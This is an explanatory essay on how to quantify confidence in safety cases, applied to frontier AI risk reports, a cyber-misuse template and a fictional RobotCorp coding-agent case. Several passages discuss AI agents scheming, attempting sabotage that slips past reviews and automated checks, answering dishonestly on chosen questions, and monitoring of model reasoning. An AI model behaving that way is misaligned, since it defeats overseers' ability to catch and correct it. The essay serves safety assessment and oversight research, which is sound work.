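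A second argument can reduce the chance that every argument is flawed. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis of black holes had three parts, and all three would have to be wrong for it to fail completely. First, any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate would have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, and it would be hard to explain how it could. Third, if black holes were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

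Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, they say, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, and a 10% chance that they should raise an estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, the result is about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

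### From confidence in the parts to confidence in the whole

Bloomfield and Rushby give the same formula, which they credit to a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They use it to combine the risk estimated in a safety case with the assessors' confidence in that case. Most of their report is about how to calculate this confidence from confidence in the individual claims.

Two previously recommended rules estimate confidence in a claim that depends on several necessary subclaims. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each subclaim and assumes that the subclaims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubt in each subclaim (1 minus the confidence) and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower bound whether or not the subclaims are independent. With 20 subclaims at 99% each, the product rule gives 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the sum-of-doubts rule gives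 80%.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Confidence falls at every level of the argument, so it is always very low at the top, and the result depends little on how the argument works. A developer who adds a second, independent reason to believe a claim has strengthened the case, but both rules would lower the confidence in it. The rules assume that one failed subclaim is enough to defeat the claim above it, which is how logic treats a list of premises. Subclaims can also support a claim in other ways, and the new method distinguishes four:

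- Diverse subclaims support the same conclusion by different means. If they are independent, the remaining doubt is the product of their doubts.
- Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate set of circumstances. Confidence is their average, weighted by each set's share of the total concern.
- A contained subclaim addresses only concerns that another subclaim already addresses, so it adds nothing. Confidence is the higher of the two.
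- Cumulative subclaims build on each other. The assessor multiplies confidence in the first by confidence in the second given the first, and so on.

The choice between these can matter more than the numbers. The table shows the results for Bloomfield and Rushby's example of three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | at least 55% |
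| All necessary and independent | 61% |
| Cumulative (90%, then 89% and 95% given the earlier ones) | 76% |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | 85% |
| Contained | 90% |
| Diverse and independent | 99.7% |

An assessor who wants a high number has a reason to call subclaims diverse, because the doubts in diverse subclaims are multiplied together. The method partly guards against this with a side-claim, which states the conditions under which a step of the argument works. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they leave a doubt of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, which means 99.5% confidence. But the assessors are only 90% sure of the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent, so they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%.

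This is less than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take it to show that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But the test results would still stand if the methods were not independent, so confidence should not fall below 95%. Multiplying gives too low a figure here because it treats a failed side-claim as if it left no support at all.

The partitioned rule can err in the other direction and overstate confidence. In another of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else. Confidence that the system can handle each is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. That average is correct if exactly one of the three situations will arise. If the system must handle all three, confidence cannot exceed 80%, and it is only 68% if the subclaims are independent.

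### Two lines of argument

Engineers call a case with several lines of support a multi-legged argument. Suppose two legs support the same claim, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If they always fail together, the chance is still 5%, so the second leg does not reduce the doubt.

A small shared weakness removes much of the benefit of a second leg. Suppose the total doubt about each leg is still 5%, but this includes a 1% chance that both rely on the same mistaken definition of harm. If their other failures are independent, the chance that both legs fail is about 1.2%, nearly five times the 0.25% for fully independent legs. More testing under the same definition could not bring it below 1%.

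*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses a case in which an expert wants to claim that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is a formal verification that the system meets its specification. An oracle judges the output of each test. If the specification is wrong, the verification may be worthless, and the oracle is more likely to be wrong too.

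A Bayesian network, a graph of which quantities depend directly on which others, represented the expert's beliefs. With one set of beliefs, verification and testing each left a doubt of 12% alone and 4.5% together. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. With another set, verification left 12%, testing left 7.4%, and both together left 6.2%, so verification added very little to testing. In this second set, the expert gave a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle were both wrong, compared with 4% if the two errors were independent.

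Passing every test can even lower confidence. In one of their examples, the expert begins 99.6% sure that the claim is true, but after 17,921 tests without a failure, confidence falls to 66.8%. The expert's beliefs implied about seven failures in that many tests if the specification was correct. A faulty oracle explains the perfect record better, so the probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. A faulty oracle also makes a wrong specification more likely, and the expert believed that systems built to a wrong specification usually fail often.

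Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that produce this result, but the reasoning seems sound. If earlier versions of an AI model failed a few safety tests in every thousand and a new one fails none in 20,000, an assessor should check the grader before concluding that the new version is safer.

### An attempt on a cyber-misuse case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier rules to part of a published template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The part they examined claims that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

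- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The system goes offline within one day of the safety case failing.

The researchers first checked the argument's logic. The three periods add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so they added this condition as a side-claim. They then looked for defeaters, such as evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure. Finally, they assigned a probability to each piece of support and combined these into a probability for the main claim.

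For illustration, they assumed that the evidence gave 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three subclaims, and they assigned a confidence to each side-claim. Including the side-claims lowered confidence in the subclaims to 48%, 81% and 56%. The product rule then gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave a lower bound of zero.

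This small part of the case has seven numbers. Each would have to be about 99.3% for the main claim to reach 95% confidence. If a full case had 100 such numbers, the sum-of-doubts rule would require 99.95% for each. Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example with their new method. They classified the subclaims as cumulative, since each step relies on the one before, and again got about 22%. The low figure therefore reflects the plan, which is unlikely to work because it needs three uncertain steps to succeed in a row, rather than the old rules.

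Some claims in a safety argument follow directly from a test result, but others are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. To estimate probabilities for the forecasts, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

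They first tested the panel on 100 resolved questions from Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters, and its probabilities were less extreme. They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the template was to hold. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for "developers are disincentivized from shutdowns". It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning.

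When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 points. The method is therefore reproducible, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. As with Lorenz and Fritz's panels, good calibration on checkable questions may not carry over to the ones that matter. The panel also avoids extreme probabilities, so it is poorly suited to supplying figures such as 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues suggest using its estimates to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and did not use them in the calculation above.

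Some numbers were hard to obtain because they required estimating the harm from types of attack that don't exist yet. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model for such attacks, but if there is doubt about the monitoring, assessing the resulting risk means estimating their harm anyway. Barrett and colleagues still recommend looking for the numbers, because the search improves the safety case even when the numbers are not credible.

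### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Many safety engineers would not accept even that. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. The most detailed criticism comes from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who examined 12 methods and constructed examples in which the methods give implausible results. They also found that the methods' inventors had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing whether they work.

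In one type of counterexample, a claim has 20 subclaims, of which 19 have high confidence and one has very low confidence. A method that averages them still gives high confidence in the claim. In another, two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, so the average is 72.5%. If someone divides the 95% subclaim into ten smaller ones at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence. In a third, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but under one method, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

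Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method calculates confidence only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. Nobody would accept a subclaim with very low confidence as true, so the first and third examples would never reach the calculation. They call the second contrived, because ten small sets of tests would each give less confidence than one large set. A better answer may be to weight subclaims by risk. If the ten smaller subclaims share the original's weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

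The reply works for extreme cases, but it relies heavily on a yes-or-no judgement of soundness. Suppose assessors accept one subclaim at 70% confidence and 19 others at 99%. The average is 97.6%, but if the claim needs all 20 to be true, confidence in it cannot exceed 70%. Assessors can catch this by also calculating the sum of doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend for finding weak points.

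Reviewers of one AI safety case also put logic before numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case included no analysis of how much confidence its claims needed. The reviewers did not pursue this because the case still had unresolved defeaters and they had not found it logically sound.

The Challenger disaster is the standard warning against misplaced precision. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated it, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers' figure was dangerous because it left out the chance that their reasoning was wrong. A manager who gave the engineers even a 10% chance of being right should have estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000.

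They would not necessarily have done better without numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that when doing nothing also carries risks, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting the imprecision of an estimate. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence for a star on one side of six, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. You have evidence against a star on two sides, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between the two measures your ignorance, which a single estimate of 1/3, based only on the sides you have seen, would not show.

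For AI risk, Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 claims to know a great deal, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 claims to know almost nothing. Both would report a 25% probability of catastrophe if they ignored the third number and divided the first by the sum of the first two. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is the first number plus the third, is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second. More research is likely to change the second expert's mind much more.

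Engineers use a similar scheme for machine learning components. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a system that detects traffic cones found 2,334 and missed 106. The method turns this into a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. If the system had found 22 cones and missed one, the detection rate would be the same, but the uncertainty would be 0.08. This uncertainty depends only on the sample size, so engineers still have to judge how much to add for doubts about the quality of the data.

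Combining such opinions is also difficult. Arthur Dempster's original rule discards combinations in which the sources contradict each other and rescales the rest to total 100%. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that fault A caused an accident and gives fault B 1%, while another is 99% sure of fault C and also gives B 1%. B is the only fault that both consider possible, so the rule gives B 100%. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the theory is unsettled. They consider these methods plausible for weighing evidence but poorly suited to the logical steps of a safety case.

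A range also doesn't determine a decision, because someone still has to choose how cautious to be. For Lohn's second expert, the belief in catastrophe is 0.001 and the plausibility is 0.997. A regulator who acts on the first number might approve the system, while one who acts on the second would reject it.

Ranges are more useful for finding out whether the uncertainty matters. For the report that put the risk at 1 in a billion, the assessors might be able to say only that the chance of a flaw is between 0.1% and 5%, and that the risk given a flaw is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. The total risk is then between about 1 in 90 million and 1 in 200. If the regulator's limit is 1 in 100, the system passes anywhere in that range. If the limit is 1 in a million, the assessors cannot yet tell whether it passes. They should then try to narrow the range for the risk given a flaw, which spans a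 factor of 10,000, compared with 50 for the chance of a flaw.

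## What do published AI safety cases conclude, and when is that enough?

Frontier AI developers mostly state their conclusions in words. They rarely publish the numerical estimate needed to compare a model's risk with a limit such as 1 in a million.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assesses whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has since repeated the assessment for newer models, including in the system card (a technical safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the decision to release GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) calls its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

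| Document | Conclusion | Main evidence | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report | Risk is "very low, but not fully negligible" | Capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring data | How low "very low" is |
| Anthropic on Claude Fable 5.1 | Alignment risk is "low rather than very low" | The same kinds of evidence, plus recent incidents | How much the incidents should change the rating |
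| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Tests of safeguards, monitoring of the model's reasoning | What is sufficient |
| Google DeepMind on scheming | Scheming cannot cause severe harm in Google's internal use | Tests of stealth and situational awareness | Whether severe harm requires both abilities |

None of these conclusions contains a number. The ratings "low" and "very low" are also not calculated, so mistakes in them are hard to notice. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had called alignment risk "low", while the body called it "very low".

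In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Raising the rating was sensible because Anthropic had found a reason to trust its earlier evidence less, even though it had not measured a higher rate of catastrophe. But without a number, outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Some of the supporting claims are comparisons with other systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues in part that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as very low risk. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that Astra handles difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, explain that developers often lack a stable standard of correct behaviour, so they infer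 that a system is safe if it does no worse than an existing one. Often nobody has certified the existing system. Any error in assessing the baseline also carries over to the comparison, and Anthropic gave up its "very low" rating about three weeks after relying on it for Opus 5.

A rating also covers only the hazards and safeguards its authors considered. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that offensive cyber has no chapter or rating of its own in the company's report, although it drove more of the changes than anything else. Anthropic also disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, so they gave no protection there, however accurate they were. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters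 off*, roughly 50,000 people had access during that time.

Outside reviewers can object to an argument without having their own estimate. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation organisation METR, examines a February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. It concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim may still be true. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request such reviews.

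OpenAI's conclusion depends on what "sufficiently" means. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability of severe harm. For Astra, OpenAI set up monitoring of the model's reasoning in all agentic uses, including training, and it planned tests by government agencies and outside organisations. These measures should reduce the risk, but OpenAI's leaders still have to judge whether they reduce it enough.

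Google DeepMind uses estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to decide which scenarios to prioritise, though its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls these estimates "highly uncertain". This is a reasonable use of poor estimates, because if every estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the ranking would stay the same, but a claim that the total risk is acceptable could be badly wrong.

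### A claim of less than 1 in 10,000

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* presents a safety case for the claim that a coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The agent, based on Gemini 2.5, would write software for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. The claim covers any updates to the agent. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

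The researchers divided the 1 in 10,000 into three budgets:

- 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice
- 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes
- 1 in 40,000 for scheming by the agent

The researchers left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that they did not write, so no argument yet supports three quarters of the total risk budget. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the company's own systems, such as its finances. The researchers had not decided how to split the budget for scheming between these two routes, but their claim about the robots' code already uses all of it.

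Three arguments support that claim. The agent may be unable to scheme, reviewers and automated checks should catch harmful code, and physical limits on the robot should prevent injury if harmful code gets through. The researchers expect to drop the first argument because its evidence is weak.

Suppose the agent attempts sabotage once in three months and the checks catch 99% of attempts. To keep the risk within 1 in 40,000, the physical limits can fail at most 1 in 400 times when needed. If the agent makes ten attempts, the limits can fail at most 1 in 4,000 times. Both figures hold only if code that escapes the checks is no more likely than other harmful code to get past the physical limits.

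The case contains no such calculation because the researchers have not yet gathered the evidence for these safeguards, so the 1 in 10,000 is a target for the system, not an estimate of its risk. One planned test would spread a malicious change over two to five code submissions and measure how often the checks detect it. The researchers list 18 defeaters. One is that nobody has derived the target or assessed confidence in it. Another is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. A third is that using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, which the researchers think no further evidence could rule out.

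Looking for defeaters did improve the design. The researchers dropped an assumption from Google DeepMind's case that oversight which works for human employees will also work for AI. They also tied the claim to a particular model version and a particular set of software tools and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but can't add it to the product until RobotCorp has repeated the tests.

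The researchers first asked whether the agent was ready to deploy. They found that they could not support deployment, so they asked instead whether RobotCorp should pay for more work on safeguards and evidence. Funding that work is much easier to justify because the company can stop it at any time, but the decision still requires comparing costs and benefits, which the researchers did not do.

### A guarantee in the limit of training

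Another kind of safety case relies on a theoretical argument about training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving published in 2025, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the agent through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers and a judge decides who wins. The sketch has four main claims:

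1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The argument for honesty is asymptotic, meaning that it describes the result training would approach if it ran long enough and explored enough strategies. The fourth claim is meant to cover the dishonest answers that remain when a real developer stops training.

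If an AI agent is dishonest in 1 in 1,000 answers and a project uses 10,000 answers, about ten will be dishonest. Ten scattered at random may do little damage, but an agent that chooses which ten questions to answer dishonestly may ruin the project. An assessor therefore needs to know both the rate of dishonesty and how much harm the worst ten answers could do.

### The safety engineers' objections

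Feakins and colleagues object to AI developers' reliance on tests at release. They also say that AI safety cases seldom explain how a developer chose training data or methods to prevent a hazard. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

Their other main objection is that AI developers do not define hazards consistently. Some papers consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm. In other industries, engineers list the hazards first and then show how they control each one.

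RobotCorp's experience supports this objection. Its researchers were surprised that Google DeepMind's case claimed that severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness without first listing the ways harm could happen. When they compared their own case with guidance on human insiders, they found they had also missed some possible harms, such as the agent manipulating employees or helping an outsider gain access.

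The complaint about relying on tests applies less to Anthropic's reports. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 also covers monitoring, how the company responds to problems, and the security of the model's weights. But these measures mostly serve to contain a model after it is built, and Feakins and colleagues also want evidence about how developers built it.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a different criticism, which is that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is that people asked to argue for safety will stop looking for danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They agree that a case written only to confirm a decision is "paper safety". This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show that companies competing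 to release models will use it properly.

Sceptics also doubt that developers can make strong safety cases for AI that outperforms the best human experts, at least if they build it within a few years. For example, the limit might be a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe. Even if all the tests go well, an assessor might still think there is a 3% chance that the model is scheming. If successful scheming would be catastrophic, the safeguards would have to reduce the risk by another factor of 12. Sceptics think this would be difficult, and they expect companies that fail to make the case to continue anyway, because they would fall behind their competitors if they paused for several years.

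One reply is that developers could start with a model they trust and have each generation check the next, so people would not need to understand the most advanced system directly. Supporters think this could give more than 90% confidence in safety. But a remaining doubt of 10% would be 40 times the 0.25% limit.

More modestly, developers can report the risks they find, even when they cannot show that those risks are acceptable. The blogger thezvi was initially sceptical of such reports but came to value them, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed alarming information. Such reports help people decide what to do about a risk, but they do not settle whether to accept it.

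### How much risk is tolerable?

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer can stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive suggests treating an annual risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in normal circumstances, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP matters most between these levels.

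If a safeguard would cut the annual chance of a £10 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, its expected saving is £5 million a year. At a cost of £8 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it, because £8 million is not grossly disproportionate to £5 million. ALARP therefore favours safety, but the result still depends on the risk estimate. If the original risk were really 1 in 100, halving it would save an expected £50 million a year.

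Feakins and colleagues point out that if an accident could end humanity, its severity may seem infinite, and even a negligible probability would then rule out deployment. They suggest using ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to avoid this conclusion. This helps only partly, because judging whether a cost is disproportionate requires some idea of what preventing the loss is worth.

Engineers also set reliability targets for individual safeguards. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a risk assessment determines how reliable a safety function, such as emergency shutdown, has to be. That requirement sets the function's safety integrity level, from 1 to 4.

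| Level | Chance of failure when needed, if needed at most once a year | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

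In the RobotCorp example, the physical limits would have to meet level 2 if the agent attempts sabotage once and level 3 if it does so ten times.

For hardware, engineers can support these figures with data on how often components fail at random. For software, the standard instead prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels. A language model's faults are more like software faults because every copy has them, but nobody knows which training methods would bring a model up to a given level. Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart in the levels AI developers have set for themselves, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Those levels determine which capabilities require stronger safeguards, but not how often those safeguards may fail.

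### When the mean passes and the upper bound fails

Suppose a company wants to run an AI agent for three months, and the regulator tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion accident. Assessors are 90% sure that the safeguards work, in which case the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000. If the safeguards don't work, the chance is 1 in 200. The mean risk is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00051,

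or about 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit. But the assessors' 95% upper bound is 1 in 200, five times the limit, because they give that figure a 10% chance of being right.

Expected-loss reasoning uses the mean, which gives an expected loss of about $510,000. If running the agent is worth $2 million, the company should expect to gain about $1.5 million. This reasoning works well when the company makes many unrelated decisions of this size, can afford the occasional loss, and would pay for all the damage. It is less convincing when the accident would kill people who get no benefit from the agent, or when nobody could recover from it. In those cases, a regulator has good reason to use the upper bound.

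A third option is to investigate whether the safeguards work. If they don't, the expected loss is $5 million, and cancelling the deployment would avoid a net loss of $3 million. Since there is a 10% chance that they don't work, a conclusive investigation is worth up to $300,000 to the company. Running the agent and waiting to see whether an accident happens would be a poor substitute, because three months without one would lower that chance only from 10% to 9.96%.

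Both rules depend partly on judgment. The mean would exceed the limit if the 1 in 200 figure, which is largely a guess, were 1 in 100. The upper bound would fall to 1 in 100,000 if the regulator asked for 90% confidence instead of 95%. A developer who could choose the rule after seeing the estimates could get either answer, so the regulator should set both the limit and the confidence level in advance.

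### What the law requires

Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's AI Act sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or a level of confidence that a developer has to reach. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of those risks. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which asks them to justify in writing why the remaining risks are acceptable, using criteria they have defined themselves.
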